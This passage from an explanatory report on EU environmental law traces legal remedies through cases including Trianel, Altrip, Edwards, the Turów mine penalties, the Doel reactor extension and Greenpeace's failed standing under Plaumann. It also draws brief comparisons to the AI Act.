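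Ireland has not been much quicker to comply with other environmental laws. The EU adopted the Water Framework Directive in 2000. On 20 November 2025 the Court of Justice held that Ireland had still not fully and correctly written several of the directive's provisions into Irish law (Agence Europe, *Ireland condemned for incomplete and incorrect transposition of Water Framework Directive*, 2025).

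Critics also object that the Commission chooses which breaches to pursue. The Commission openly defends this, and said in a January 2017 policy statement that it would concentrate on the most important breaches, such as those that reveal a systemic weakness in a state's law. It regards many individual complaints as better suited to national courts and other bodies closer to the dispute. It generally aims to decide within a year of registering a complaint whether to send a formal notice or close the case.

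That one-year target covers only the first step, so meeting it would not have prevented the long gap after 2008. The policy of selecting cases is easier to defend, because a selected case can produce a broad ruling like the one on retention permission. But the policy would tend to leave a single badly assessed wind farm to the national courts, where its neighbours need standing and money, and can act only while the consent is still open to challenge.

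## The Lünen coal plant and environmental groups' right to sue

Once a development consent is final, its opponents depend on the Commission, as the residents of Derrybrien did. Until then, environmental groups can ask a national court to annul it. Their chances depend partly on which breaches the court lets them raise. The leading judgment on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland, Landesverband Nordrhein-Westfalen eV v Bezirksregierung Arnsberg* (2011). Lawyers call it *Trianel*, after the company behind a coal-fired power station in Lünen, in western Germany.

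### A breach that nobody could raise

Trianel, a joint venture of municipal utilities, planned a power station with a heat output of up to 1,705 megawatts, more than five times the level at which Annex I requires an EIA. Five conservation areas under the Habitats Directive, the EU's main nature conservation law, lay within eight kilometres of the site. On 6 May 2008 the district administration in Arnsberg gave Trianel a partial permit and a preliminary decision that there were no legal objections to the project. The following month BUND, the German branch of Friends of the Earth, asked the Higher Administrative Court in Münster to annul both.

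BUND relied mainly on Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive. Under this rule, if a project is likely to affect a protected area significantly, the authority may approve it only after making sure that the project will not harm the area's integrity, with narrow exceptions. Unlike the EIA Directive, the rule can therefore block a harmful project. The Münster court agreed with BUND that the assessment had not ruled out significant effects on the five areas, but German law did not allow the court to annul the permit on that ground.

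German administrative courts traditionally protect individuals' rights against the state, so a claimant must normally allege that a decision infringes their own rights. The court annuls an unlawful decision only if it infringes those rights. A rule creates an individual right only if it defines precisely enough which interest it protects, how someone might harm that interest, and whom it protects. The Münster court found that nature law, water law and the precautionary part of German pollution law failed this test because they mainly served the general public.

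Germany's Environmental Appeals Act of 2006 let recognised groups sue without showing that a decision affected their own rights, but they could rely only on environmental rules that gave rights to individuals. BUND could therefore challenge the power station only for breaches that a neighbour could also raise. The habitat rules gave neighbours no rights, so nobody could go to court over the breach the judges had found.

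A reasonable argument for the German approach is that it leaves elected governments and their officials to judge the public interest, and keeps courts from having to hear anyone who dislikes a decision. But under this approach, when a rule protects the public in general, only the officials themselves check whether they have followed it.

### Why groups may defend the public interest

The Münster court suspected that the restriction breached the EIA Directive, and referred the question to the Court of Justice in March 2009.

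The Court of Justice started from what is now Article 11. That provision does not limit the arguments claimants can use, and it treats environmental groups as having rights that a decision can impair.

The Court accepted that Germany could let individuals sue only over violations of their own rights. But Germany could not apply the same limit to environmental groups. Most EU environmental law protects the public interest, so the limit would remove most of the groups' ability to check whether authorities complied with it. A group's rights also could not depend on conditions that only other claimants can meet, such as living near an installation or suffering from its emissions.

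The Court concluded that environmental groups must be able to invoke national rules that implement EU environmental law, as well as EU environmental rules that have direct effect. BUND could therefore invoke the habitat rules. The directive's provisions on groups were also precise and unconditional enough for BUND to rely on them directly, even if German procedural law conflicted with them.

The Münster court's first question covered every environmental rule relevant to a project, but the Court answered only for rules that come from EU law. It therefore did not settle whether Germany could keep groups from relying on purely national rules.

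The AI Act's systemic-risk duties also protect the public at large, so few people could invoke them in a court that heard only claimants who could show a breach of their own rights. The Act has no provision like the one that helped BUND.

### The power station opened anyway

On 1 December 2011 the Münster court annulled the preliminary decision and the partial permit. The authorities then re-examined the effects on the protected areas and issued new approvals. The power station began commercial operation at the end of 2013.

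BUND also challenged the new approvals. The dispute was partly about how much additional air pollution is too small to matter for a protected habitat. BUND lost in Münster in June 2016 and in the Federal Administrative Court in May 2019.

As with the biogas plants in Marche, the annulment led to another assessment, which the project passed. BUND won a right that environmental groups across the EU could use, but it did not stop the power station.

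### Small groups and late arguments

States can set conditions for recognising environmental groups, and a strict enough condition would leave almost no group able to sue. Sweden required a group to have at least 2,000 members. In *Djurgården* (2009), summarised in a fact sheet by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a local association wanted to challenge a roughly one-kilometre tunnel for electricity cables in Stockholm. The Swedish courts refused to hear the challenge because the association had too few members.

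Only two associations in Sweden had enough members. The government suggested that local groups could ask one of them to sue, but the Court of Justice found this inadequate because a national association might have little interest in a local tunnel and would have to choose among many such requests. The Court held that the membership rule was incompatible with the directive's aim of wide access to justice.

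The Swedish association had been able to comment on the tunnel before the authority approved it. The Court held that this did not affect the association's right to sue, because taking part in the decision and challenging it afterwards are separate rights.

A different German restriction, called preclusion, prevented claimants from raising an objection in court if they had not raised it during the approval procedure. Its defenders argue that an authority can correct a mistake more easily if it hears about it early, and that a group should not withhold its best argument until the case reaches court.

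The Commission brought an infringement action, and in *Commission v Germany* (2015) the Court of Justice ruled against preclusion. It accepted that a new argument could sometimes delay the proceedings. But the directive requires courts to be able to review a decision's legality in full, and the Court saw no proof that full review would undermine legal certainty. Germany could still exclude arguments made abusively or in bad faith.

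People also miss a consultation because they never hear about it. In *Flausch* (2019), another case in the Court of Justice of the European Union's fact sheet, Greek authorities planned a tourist resort on the island of Ios but advertised the consultation on Syros, 55 nautical miles away and without a daily connection to Ios. Property owners and three environmental associations sued more than 18 months after the approval, although Greek law allowed only 60 days from the approval's online publication. The Court held that the authorities could not rely on that time limit against people who had lacked an adequate opportunity to find out about the procedure.

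### When a procedural fault leads to annulment

An authority can make a mistake in an EIA procedure without affecting the outcome, for example by giving the wrong room number for inspecting the files in a public notice. Annulling the approval for a motorway over such a mistake would serve no purpose. But if the claimant had to prove that the authority would have decided differently without the error, even serious faults would often go unremedied, because the authority holds most of the evidence.

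The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Altrip* (2013). The municipality of Altrip and two individuals had challenged a scheme to hold back floodwater from the Rhine, arguing that its EIA was inadequate. Germany allowed claimants to seek annulment when an authority had carried out no EIA, but not when it had carried out a defective one. The Court held that the right of review had to cover both cases, since otherwise even a worthless report could protect a project from annulment.

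It also held that a national court may uphold a consent if the fault made no difference to the decision, but the national court must not place any of the burden of proving this on the claimant. It must rely on evidence from the developer or the authority, and on the case file as a whole. It must also consider how serious the fault was, in particular whether the public was deprived of information or of the chance to take part.

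A claimant who wants a consent annulled therefore doesn't have to prove what a proper assessment would have changed, unlike a homeowner claiming damages under *Leth*.

In *Commission v Germany*, the Court applied the same principles to German legislation, which still required claimants to prove a causal link between the fault and the decision. Germany has since changed the rule, and a court that cannot determine whether such a fault influenced the decision must now presume that it did.

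German courts can also declare a plan unlawful without annulling it, and prevent the developer from using it until the authority has corrected the fault in a supplementary procedure. A group that wins a case against a road may therefore get only a better drainage plan or a new study of bats before the road is built.

### The cost of losing

Where the loser pays the winner's lawyers, the cost of a lost case can keep people out of court as effectively as a rule limiting who can sue. *Edwards* (2013) arose from a challenge to the permit for a cement works in Rugby, England. Lilian Pallikaropoulos took the case to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, and lost. The public authorities claimed about £88,000 in legal costs from her.

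The UK Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what "not prohibitively expensive" meant. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, the costs must not exceed the claimant's means, and must not be objectively unreasonable either. A rich claimant therefore has some protection too. National courts may also consider:

- the claimant's prospects of success;
- the importance of the case for the claimant and the environment;
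- the complexity of the law;
- whether the claim is frivolous;
- whether legal aid or another scheme limits the costs.

Pallikaropoulos had gone ahead with her case, but that did not prove she could afford it. The protection also had to apply in the same way on appeal. In December 2013 the Supreme Court ordered her to pay £25,000.

In a later Irish case, *North East Pylon* (2018), a landowner and a campaign group asked for permission to challenge the consent procedure for a line of about 300 electricity pylons. The High Court refused because they had applied too early, and the costs of this preliminary stage alone came to more than €500,000. The Court of Justice held that the cost rule applied to this stage too, even if the challenge was frivolous, although a national court could take the weakness of the case into account when setting a reasonable amount.

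*Edwards* leaves judges much discretion over costs, so a group may not know its likely bill when it decides whether to sue. The directive also does not require the state to pay for a group's lawyers and experts.

### How often German groups win

The Independent Institute for Environmental Issues (UfU) in Berlin has been involved in a series of studies of German group lawsuits since 2013. It describes itself as both a research institute and a citizens' organisation, and its director strongly supports these lawsuits. The most detailed recent figures come from *Wissenschaftliche Unterstützung des Rechtsschutzes in Umweltangelegenheiten in der 20. Legislaturperiode* (Zschiesche, Schneider and Schmidt, 2025), a study for the German environment agency.

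The researchers looked for cases in which a court gave its first decision between 2021 and 2023. They searched legal databases and the websites of recognised environmental groups, then asked the most active groups and their lawyers about other cases. They found 208 cases, or about 69 a year, compared with 63 a year in 2017–2020 and 35 a year in 2013–2016. They attribute the increase since 2017 mainly to a reform that let groups challenge more kinds of decision.

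The count is probably incomplete because databases often record first-instance judgments late or not at all. Asking the groups revealed settlements and other cases that never reached a published judgment, but it could bias the sample if groups keep better records of the cases they won.

By June 2024, courts had decided the main proceedings in 111 of the cases. The groups won 49 and partly won eight, a success rate of 51.3 per cent. Zschiesche and colleagues counted a case as won even if the court only declared a plan unlawful and the authority could still correct its defects. They counted settlements as partial successes.

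They compare this with a success rate of about 12 per cent for claimants in the administrative courts generally, where most disputes had little in common with a challenge to a power station. In 2019 these courts closed 74,148 main proceedings, excluding asylum cases. The authorities lost 2,821 completely and 1,389 partly, and settled 4,246. Counting all three as successes for claimants gives a rate of 11.4 per cent.

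A closer comparison is with the 84 cases on large technical projects that higher administrative courts decided at first instance in 2019. The claimants succeeded at least partly in 13 of them, or 15.5 per cent.

The groups' own results also vary widely by subject. The figures below are from Zschiesche and colleagues, and "won" includes partial successes.

| Subject of the lawsuit | Decided | Won | Still open |
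|---|---|---|---|
| Local development plans | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Hunting rules | 8 | 6 | 23 |
| Exemptions from species protection | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Building permits | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Works on rivers and other waters | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Wind turbines | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| Roads | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Railways | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Power plants and energy lines | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In cases about wind turbines, roads, railways, works on waters and energy projects, the groups won 13 of 40, or about a third. That is about twice the success rate for large technical projects in 2019. In all other cases they won 44 of 71, which brings their overall success rate to 51 per cent, about four times the rate for all administrative claims. Just over half of the 208 cases also relied on the rights to sue that Germany added in 2017, which mostly concern smaller decisions that need no EIA. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to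 EIA litigation.

The open cases might change these results somewhat. In the five categories with the most open cases, the environmental groups had won 43 interim proceedings and lost 26. They did well in those on hunting rules but won only five of 18 on wind turbines.

Selection explains some of the difference between groups and other claimants. Only 34 of Germany's 399 recognised groups sued in these three years. A group can challenge the worst of many permits, whereas someone whose own building application has failed has only one decision to contest. Groups can also invoke public-interest rules that individuals cannot, and officials told the researchers that groups litigate more professionally.

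Zschiesche and colleagues conclude that the groups usually sue only when their prospects are good. The success rate therefore shows that judges often agree with groups about the decisions they choose to challenge, not that half of all German permits are unlawful. It might even mean that groups sue too rarely, if they lack the money to bring less certain cases.

### Whether lawsuits delay projects over formalities

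Critics of lawsuits by environmental groups say the suits hold up roads, railways and wind farms over procedural details. The German government has adopted part of this argument. Its reform of the Environmental Appeals Act is meant to speed up infrastructure by shortening court proceedings, according to the Bundestag committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026). In a statement to that committee, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zu dem Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Umwelt-Rechtsbehelfsgesetzes*, the lawyer Bauer (2026) agrees that court proceedings need to be faster.

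Opponents of the reform reply that there are few such lawsuits. A paper critical of the bill, published by the Bundestag, puts the average at 66 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of all claims in the administrative courts. Only 4.3 a year concern roads. Groups sue over wind turbines about 12 times a year, while Germany added 745 onshore turbines in 2023, according to Zschiesche and Schneider's summary of their study (2025).

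The share of all administrative claims is weak evidence, because one lawsuit against a motorway can affect more people than a thousand disputes over building permits. The comparison with wind turbines is stronger evidence, although a single lawsuit may cover several turbines.

Zschiesche and colleagues also tested whether the end of preclusion had made court cases longer, as one would expect if groups were saving arguments for the judge. The time from the lawsuit to the first main judgment averaged 24.8 months in 41 road and railway cases before *Commission v Germany*, and 23.7 months in 33 such cases after Germany changed its law in 2017.

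They also found little sign that groups were skipping consultations. The group had taken part earlier in 43 of the 51 cases where this was known, but the information was missing for nearly half of all recorded cases. German courts could already reject arguments that a claimant had raised abusively, but did not use that rule in any group case between 2021 and 2023. Perhaps groups rarely hold arguments back, or perhaps courts find it hard to prove that they do.

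These findings are good evidence that preclusion did little to speed up the courts, but they do not rule out that lawsuits delay projects. Two years is a long time for a developer whose lender is waiting, and the study did not measure the extra reports that authorities may commission because they expect a lawsuit.

In some of the slowest cases, the authority had made a mistake. When a claimant challenged a section of the A20 motorway near Westerstede in June 2018, the authority waited a year and then asked the court to suspend the case so it could correct the road's drainage plans. It finished the corrections in February 2021, and the court gave judgment 17 months later. Without the lawsuit, construction might have started sooner, but possibly with the uncorrected drainage plans.

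The success figures do not separate procedural faults from substantive ones, so it is hard to tell how many successful lawsuits concern mere formalities. *Altrip* lets courts disregard faults that made no difference to the decision, which should filter out the most trivial. *Trianel* itself concerned a substantive question: whether the authority had ruled out damage to protected habitats.

Zschiesche and colleagues also interviewed 30 judges, lawyers, officials, developers and members of environmental groups in 2023. Officials and environmental groups thought that lawsuits could lead to better decisions, while business representatives were often more negative. More than two-thirds of interviewees doubted that Germany's recent laws to speed up planning had worked. By far their most common suggestion was more money and staff for authorities and courts. *Wie die Natur Recht bekommt* (2025),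 a paper by NABU, one of the groups that sue most often, argues that lawsuits make planning more legally secure and are a last resort after authorities have ignored earlier warnings.

### Plans to narrow the right to sue

According to a July presentation by UfU (2026), the German reform would let environmental groups challenge more decisions and would no longer require recognised groups to have a democratic internal structure. Both changes respond to conflicts with EU law and the Aarhus Convention. However, the law still lists the decisions that groups can challenge instead of giving them a general right to sue over breaches of environmental law.

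The reform also brings back a form of preclusion. According to UfU, a group could be barred from relying on an objection if it knew of the objection earlier and deliberately and culpably withheld it until the lawsuit, or if it passed up an opportunity to take part in the approval procedure and raised the objection only in court.

The rule on deliberately withheld arguments is close to the bad-faith exception the Court of Justice allowed in 2015, but the rule on groups that did not take part looks much more like the preclusion the Court rejected, at least for projects that need an EIA.

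Under German law, a lawsuit can have suspensive effect, which means the developer cannot use the permit until the court decides. The committee report on the reform also says that lawsuits should no longer have this effect. A group that wanted to stop construction before the ruling would then have to ask the court for an interim order. This change may matter more than preclusion, because a group can win its case after the developer has already felled a forest.

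The Bundestag passed the act on 25 June 2026. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had until 25 September to respond, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Umwelt-Rechtsbehelfsgesetzes und weiterer umweltrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026).

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed measures to speed up environmental assessments, but they cannot change the EIA Directive unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt them. In July 2026 UfU described Germany's new preclusion rule as anticipating changes in EU law, so Germany was legislating before the EU had clearly allowed it to.

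Even an amended directive might not be enough, because the Aarhus Convention binds the EU and EU legislation has to comply with it. In *Stichting Varkens in Nood* (2021), a Dutch case about a pig farm, the Court of Justice held that the Convention does not allow states to require an environmental group to have taken part in the earlier procedure before it can challenge this kind of project. A rule that lets the group sue but excludes some of its arguments is slightly different, so a court might allow it. But if the group had no other arguments, the effect would be the same.

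UfU is now collecting data on group lawsuits from 2024 to 2027, in a project that runs until November 2028.

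## Stopping unlawful projects at the Turów mine and the Doel reactors

EIA cases often take years, and a mine or power station can do much of its damage before the court rules. A court may therefore have to decide whether a project must stop while the case is pending, as happened with the Turów coal mine in Poland. If the project is unlawful, the court may also have to decide whether to let it continue because stopping it would risk power cuts, an issue that arose with two nuclear reactors at Doel in Belgium.

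### A mine on the border

Turów is an open-cast lignite (brown coal) mine near the point where Poland, the Czech Republic and Germany meet. It belongs to PGE, a state-controlled Polish energy group, and supplies a neighbouring power station. Turów provided 7 per cent of Poland's electricity in 2023, according to Notes from Poland.

The mine's licence dated from 1994 and was due to expire in 2020. In March 2020 the Polish climate minister extended it to 2026 without an EIA. A 2008 Polish law allowed one such extension of up to six years.

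Czech villagers feared that the mine was draining the groundwater that fed their wells. The Commission normally brings infringement actions, but Article 259 TFEU also lets one member state sue another after taking its complaint to the Commission, though member states rarely do so. On 17 December 2020 the Commission issued a reasoned opinion finding that the extension had breached the EIA Directive, according to the Court press release reproduced in Debrecen Sun's *Poland must immediately cease lignite extraction activities in the Turów mine*. The Czech Republic then brought the case itself on 26 February 2021.

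### The order to stop mining

The Czech Republic also asked the Court of Justice for an interim measure, an order that applies until the final judgment. To get one, an applicant must show that it has an arguable case and that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The judge then weighs the interests on both sides.

On 21 May 2021 the Court's Vice-President ordered Poland to stop mining immediately, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice orders Poland to stop lignite extraction* reported. The case was arguable because Polish law had allowed the extension without an assessment. Continued mining was also likely to lower the groundwater that people on the Czech side used for drinking, and a later judgment could not reverse that loss.

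Poland replied that closing the mine would shut down the power station, threaten the electricity supply and destroy jobs. The Vice-President accepted that such interests could count, but found that Poland had not proved a real threat to its electricity supply. Lost jobs and investments were mainly financial harm, which the EU courts seldom treat as irreparable because money can make up for it later. (An AI company that asked the EU courts to suspend an order withdrawing its model would face the same difficulty if it relied on lost sales.)

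### €500,000 a day

Poland kept mining. According to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Polish officials repeatedly made clear they did not intend to comply. On 7 June the Czech Republic asked the Court to impose a penalty of €5 million a day.

Poland instead asked the Vice-President to lift the order. According to EU Reporter, it argued that stopping the mine could interrupt heating and drinking water supplies. On 20 September she refused and ordered Poland to pay €500,000 a day, a tenth of what the Czechs wanted. Notes from Poland's *Poland fined €500,000 per day for not complying with EU order* (2021) quotes her finding that compliance was necessary to avoid "serious and irreparable harm to the environment and human health".

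The treaty does not expressly allow daily penalties at the interim stage. The Court had claimed the power to impose them in 2017, in a dispute over logging in Poland's Białowieża forest, because interim orders are of little use if states can ignore them without penalty. The power makes enforcement much faster. Ireland paid nothing over Derrybrien until a second judgment, 11 years after the first, whereas Poland owed money over Turów four months after the interim order, before any ruling on whether it had broken the law.

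Even so, the penalty may have been too low to make Poland stop the mining. The mine's environmental decision allowed it to extract up to 11.5 million tonnes of lignite a year, so at full output €500,000 a day came to about €16 a tonne. As at Derrybrien, the state owed the money, not its own company. Ordering that company, PGE, to stop would also have been unpopular in a region that depended on the mine.

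### The settlement and the unpaid bill

The two governments signed a settlement on 3 February 2022, and the Court removed the case from its register the next day. The Court therefore never decided whether the 2020 extension was lawful.

Poland agreed to pay €45 million. *Sąd nie ma wątpliwości*, on the mining news site nettg.pl, reports that €35 million was compensation and €10 million was for a fund for small environmental projects. Poland also agreed to complete an underground barrier to keep groundwater from draining into the pit, although its authorities had already required one in 2020.

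Other terms were new, and a later judgment of Warsaw's regional administrative court sets them out (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Warszawie, *IV SA/Wa 654/23*, 2024). Poland had to measure the groundwater every quarter. If the level in certain boreholes fell by more than eight metres in six months, the mine had to immediately stop advancing towards the Czech border. Poland also had to build an earth bank at least a kilometre long, planted with evergreens, to reduce noise, light and dust.

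The interim order was meant to stop the mining but never did. But it probably strengthened the Czech position in the negotiations, because Poland owed another €3.5 million for every week the talks lasted. The Czech government could drop its lawsuit in exchange for water protection and money. German neighbours and environmental groups had no say in that decision, and once the case ended there was no order left to enforce.

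Poland had still not paid the penalty, which had reached €68.5 million over 137 days, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. Poland sued the Commission, arguing that the settlement had cancelled the penalty retroactively. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, rejected this argument on 29 May 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court maintains Poland's obligation to pay the daily penalty* (2024).

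Poland appealed, and lost again on 22 January 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal*, 2026). The settlement had ended the penalty from then on but could not cancel what Poland already owed. Otherwise, a state could ignore an interim order for months and then escape the accumulated penalty by paying its opponent to settle.

Collecting the money was comparatively easy because the EU could deduct it from its regular payments to Poland. *Answer given by Mr Sinkevičius on behalf of the European Commission* cites the possibility of deductions as a reason the Commission did not need to consider other measures. However, deductions could not make Poland close the mine.

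### The groups' case in the Polish courts

Environmental groups and local governments were meanwhile challenging Turów's environmental decision. A Polish mine needs such a decision, which sets conditions after an EIA, as well as a mining licence from the minister. The regional environmental authority in Wrocław issued the decision in January 2020, covering mining until 2044, and gave it immediate effect so PGE could use it while appeals continued.

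This time there had been an assessment, and the opponents attacked its quality. On 30 September 2022 the national environmental authority changed parts of the decision and upheld the rest. The minister relied on this when extending the licence from 2026 to 2044 in February 2023, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Spór o Turów nie jest zakończony. Kluczowa decyzja dopiero przed PGE*.

The challengers, who included a German city near the mine and the Czech and German branches of Greenpeace, asked the Warsaw court to suspend the environmental decision until it ruled on the case. The court did so in June 2023 because mining risked significant damage to the environment. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki called the ruling unlawful, and the Polish government said that stopping operations was "not an option".

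Poland's Supreme Administrative Court overturned the suspension within weeks, on 18 July, calling energy security a constitutional value, according to Engineering News' *Polish court overturns decision to suspend permit for Turow mine*. PAP's *Supreme court revokes environmental permit suspension Turow mine* reported that the court held that the lower court should have considered the general public interest.

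The criticism is fair if the lower court looked only at the environmental side. But a court that weighs energy security also needs to assess how likely a shortage is. In 2021 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice found Poland's evidence on this point inadequate.

On 13 March 2024 the Warsaw court gave its main judgment and annulled the 2022 decision. The groups won on a narrow ground: the national environmental authority had ignored the Czech–Polish settlement that had ended another case against the mine. The authority believed the agreement did not bind it because parliament had not ratified it. The court disagreed, because the agreement bound the government and the authority answered to a minister. The authority had to write the groundwater monitoring and the earth bank into its decision, and consider whether the EIA report needed additions.

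The groups lost on their other complaints. The judges accepted the authority's view that the mine and its power station contributed a negligible share of Poland's greenhouse gas emissions in 2018. They also agreed that the authority could leave the flooding of the exhausted pit, which might take about 100 years, to a future assessment.

The groups objected that the authorities had not consulted the public again about material that PGE supplied during the appeal. The court found no breach. It added that challengers would in any case have to prove what the public had missed and how the decision would have differed. That requirement is hard to reconcile with *Altrip*, where the Court of Justice held that a national court may not place that burden on the claimant.

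The annulment did not stop the mine either. TVP World's *Administrative court overturns decision on Turow mine* reports that the presiding judge said this when explaining the ruling. The mining licence was a separate decision, and PGE appealed against the annulment. A union leader at the mine warned in 2024 that mining would have to end in 2026 if the ruling stood, Notes from Poland reported. But in July 2026 the appeal was still pending before the Supreme Administrative Court, and PGE was mining under its licence, which runs to 2044.

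Opponents lost two related cases that summer. On 18 June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court refused to let the Frank Bold Foundation, an environmental law group, reopen the licence that ran to 2026, as nettg.pl's *Górnicza spółka wygrała proces z ekologami. Poszło o koncesję* reports. By then, the extension that the Czech Republic had challenged in 2021 had run its full six years. On 2 July the same court upheld the immediate effect of the 2020 environmental decision. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Polish court dismisses appeals against Turow's environmental permit* (2026) criticised this ruling for allowing more pollution. The ruling did not decide the appeal over the 2024 annulment.

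### Two reactors and a change of mind

Belgium decided in 2003 to phase out nuclear power, which meant the Doel 1 and Doel 2 reactors near Antwerp had to close in 2015. Doel 1 stopped producing electricity that February, but in June parliament passed a law giving both reactors another ten years. Cenevska (2021), in *Environmental Protection Meets Security of Electricity Supply*, calls this "a veritable U-turn". The operator planned to spend about €700 million on upgrades.

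Nobody carried out an EIA before parliament passed the law. Two federations of environmental groups, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen, asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul it. In June 2017 that court referred eight questions to the Court of Justice. Seven governments submitted arguments, according to slides by the Belgian judge Lavrysen.

In its judgment of 29 July 2019, the Court held that the law extending Doel's operation and the upgrades together formed a project that needed an assessment. Belgium's one serious argument that the directive did not apply was that keeping a power station open is not a construction project. The Court had previously held that merely renewing a permit is not a project if it involves no physical works, but the extension at Doel necessarily involved major works that would alter the site. Doel 1 needed a further permit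 later, but this did not change the ruling because parliament had already settled the main question.

The directive lets a state exempt a specific project in exceptional cases. The Court held that a threat to electricity supply could justify this only if the state showed that the threat was reasonably probable and the project too urgent to wait for an assessment. The state would also have to consider another form of assessment and tell the public and the Commission why it was granting the exemption. Even then, it would have to consult neighbouring countries that the project might affect. A government therefore cannot skip the EIA and wait until someone sues to raise the risk of power cuts.

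### When an unlawful project may keep running

Annulling the 2015 law would have removed the reactors' right to operate. National courts must normally give full effect to EU law, even when the results are inconvenient, and only the Court of Justice can allow an exception.

In 2012, the Court ruled on another case brought by Inter-Environnement Wallonie. The Walloon authorities had adopted a programme against nitrate pollution from farms without the required environmental assessment. Annulling it would have left the water with less protection, so the Court allowed a national court to keep the programme in force temporarily, on strict conditions.

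At Doel the interest on the other side was electricity. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court on the case, thought that security of supply could also justify a temporary exception, as Agence Europe reported. The Court agreed. It held that a national court may exceptionally keep an unlawful measure in force if:

- national law gives the court that power;
- ending the measure would create a "genuine and serious threat" of an interruption to the country's electricity supply;
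- no other means could remove the threat, including electricity from elsewhere in the EU's internal market;
- the measure stays in force only as long as strictly necessary to remedy the breach.

The headline summary of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations* (2019) includes the threat to electricity supply. According to the case note *Fear of the Dark*, the judgment adds electricity shortages to the reasons for regularising a project after the event.

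The test is demanding because a government has to show that no alternative, such as imports, other power stations or lower demand, could fill the gap. Higher electricity prices, job losses or a loss to the operator would not be enough.

The size of the project matters too. In *A and Others* (2020), about a Belgian wind farm, the Court held that an unlawful consent could stay in force only if annulling it threatened significant consequences for the electricity supply of the whole country. A few wind turbines will hardly ever meet that standard. A station that produces 7 per cent of a country's electricity, like the one at Turów, might meet it when imports were scarce, but its share of output alone would not prove that closing it would cause blackouts.

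Local emergencies fit the test less well. If closing a mine cut off a town's only source of heating, residents could suffer badly while the national electricity supply remained secure. A court might extend the exception to cover that case, since the Court of Justice has already applied it beyond electricity supply, to nitrate pollution. The court would presumably still expect evidence that the town had no other way to get heat.

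Under the *Doel* test, a shortage justifies keeping an unlawful measure only until the authorities can finish the assessment they should have carried out, even though the shortage may last for decades. This prevents a government from turning a temporary exception into a permanent consent. However, the test is weakened because the government that broke the law also largely controls how quickly the assessment gets done.

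The Belgian Constitutional Court dealt with that weakness by setting a deadline. In judgment 34/2020 of 5 March 2020, it annulled the 2015 law but kept its effects in force until parliament adopted a new law after a proper assessment, or until 31 December 2022 at the latest. Belgium then carried out the assessment, including cross-border consultations, and parliament passed a new law in 2022.

Belgium had almost three years between the annulment and the deadline. An assessment of two old reactors, with consultations in several countries, could hardly have been done in a few weeks. But if the government expected to lose, it could have started earlier, because the Court of Justice had already found in July 2019 that an assessment was necessary, and the two federations had argued this for years before.

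By the end of 2022, the reactors had used up about seven and a half of their ten extra years, so the late assessment could affect only the remaining time. Doel 1 shut down in February 2025 and Doel 2 that November, almost exactly on the dates set by the 2015 law.

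## The Greenpeace case and outsiders' access to the EU courts

In most of the cases so far, the objectors challenged a decision by a national authority. But only the EU courts can annul a decision by the European Commission, and outsiders rarely have standing there. The leading environmental example is the Greenpeace case, which concerns EU funding for two Spanish power stations.

### Two power stations in the Canary Islands

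In March 1991 the Commission granted Spain up to 108.6 million ecus (the euro's predecessor) towards two power stations that the electricity company Unelco was building on Gran Canaria and Tenerife. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Stichting Greenpeace Council (Greenpeace International) and Others v Commission* (1998), the Commission was to pay in yearly instalments and could reduce or suspend the aid if it found an irregularity.

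In December 1991 two residents told the Commission that the works on Gran Canaria were unlawful because Unelco had not carried out an EIA, and asked it to stop them. Another resident wrote in November 1992 that construction had begun on both islands before the regional planning commission had issued the environmental declarations that Spanish law required. The planning commission issued them the following month.

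Greenpeace asked the Commission what it had done about the power stations. A senior official replied that he could not say, because this concerned the Commission's internal decision-making. At a meeting in October 1993, the Commission confirmed that it had already paid Spain 40 million ecus.

That December, Greenpeace asked the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, to annul the decision to pay about 12 million ecus of this. European Sources Online reported that sixteen islanders and two local environmental groups joined it. They argued that the Commission could not lawfully pay for projects that broke EU environmental law.

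The court dismissed the case in 1995 without deciding whether the payments were lawful. It held that the power stations affected the residents, fishermen and farmers among the claimants in the same way as everyone else who lived or worked in the area. Their complaints to the Commission did not give them standing either, because the funding rules gave complainants no role in the procedure.

### The test from the clementine case

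Under Article 263 TFEU, a company or private person can challenge a decision addressed to them. To challenge one addressed to somebody else, they must show it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Direct concern roughly means the decision itself changes the claimant's legal position and leaves no real choice to whoever carries it out.

Individual concern is much harder to show. The test comes from the Court of Justice's *Plaumann & Co. v Commission of the European Economic Community* (1963). Germany wanted to suspend part of the customs duty on fresh mandarins and clementines from outside the Community, and the Commission refused. Plaumann, a Hamburg company that imported clementines, sued.

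The Court held that a decision must affect the claimant because of "certain attributes which are peculiar to them" or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. These attributes or circumstances must single out the claimant just as the decision singles out its addressee. Plaumann failed because anyone could start importing clementines at any time.

A company can sometimes pass this test, for example if it belongs to a fixed group whose contracts the Commission knew it was about to disrupt. People who object to environmental harm almost never pass it, because other people share the same air and water.

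Greenpeace argued on appeal that this left a legal vacuum, because the courts had developed the test for economic disputes and environmental interests are never limited to a closed group of people. It proposed that claimants should instead have to show that they had suffered or were likely to suffer some harm, that the harm could be traced to the decision, and that a favourable judgment could redress it.

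The Court of Justice applied the *Plaumann* test and rejected the appeal in April 1998. The associations were denied standing along with their members, because an association that relies on its members' concerns has no better standing than they do.

### Why the answer needed a national decision

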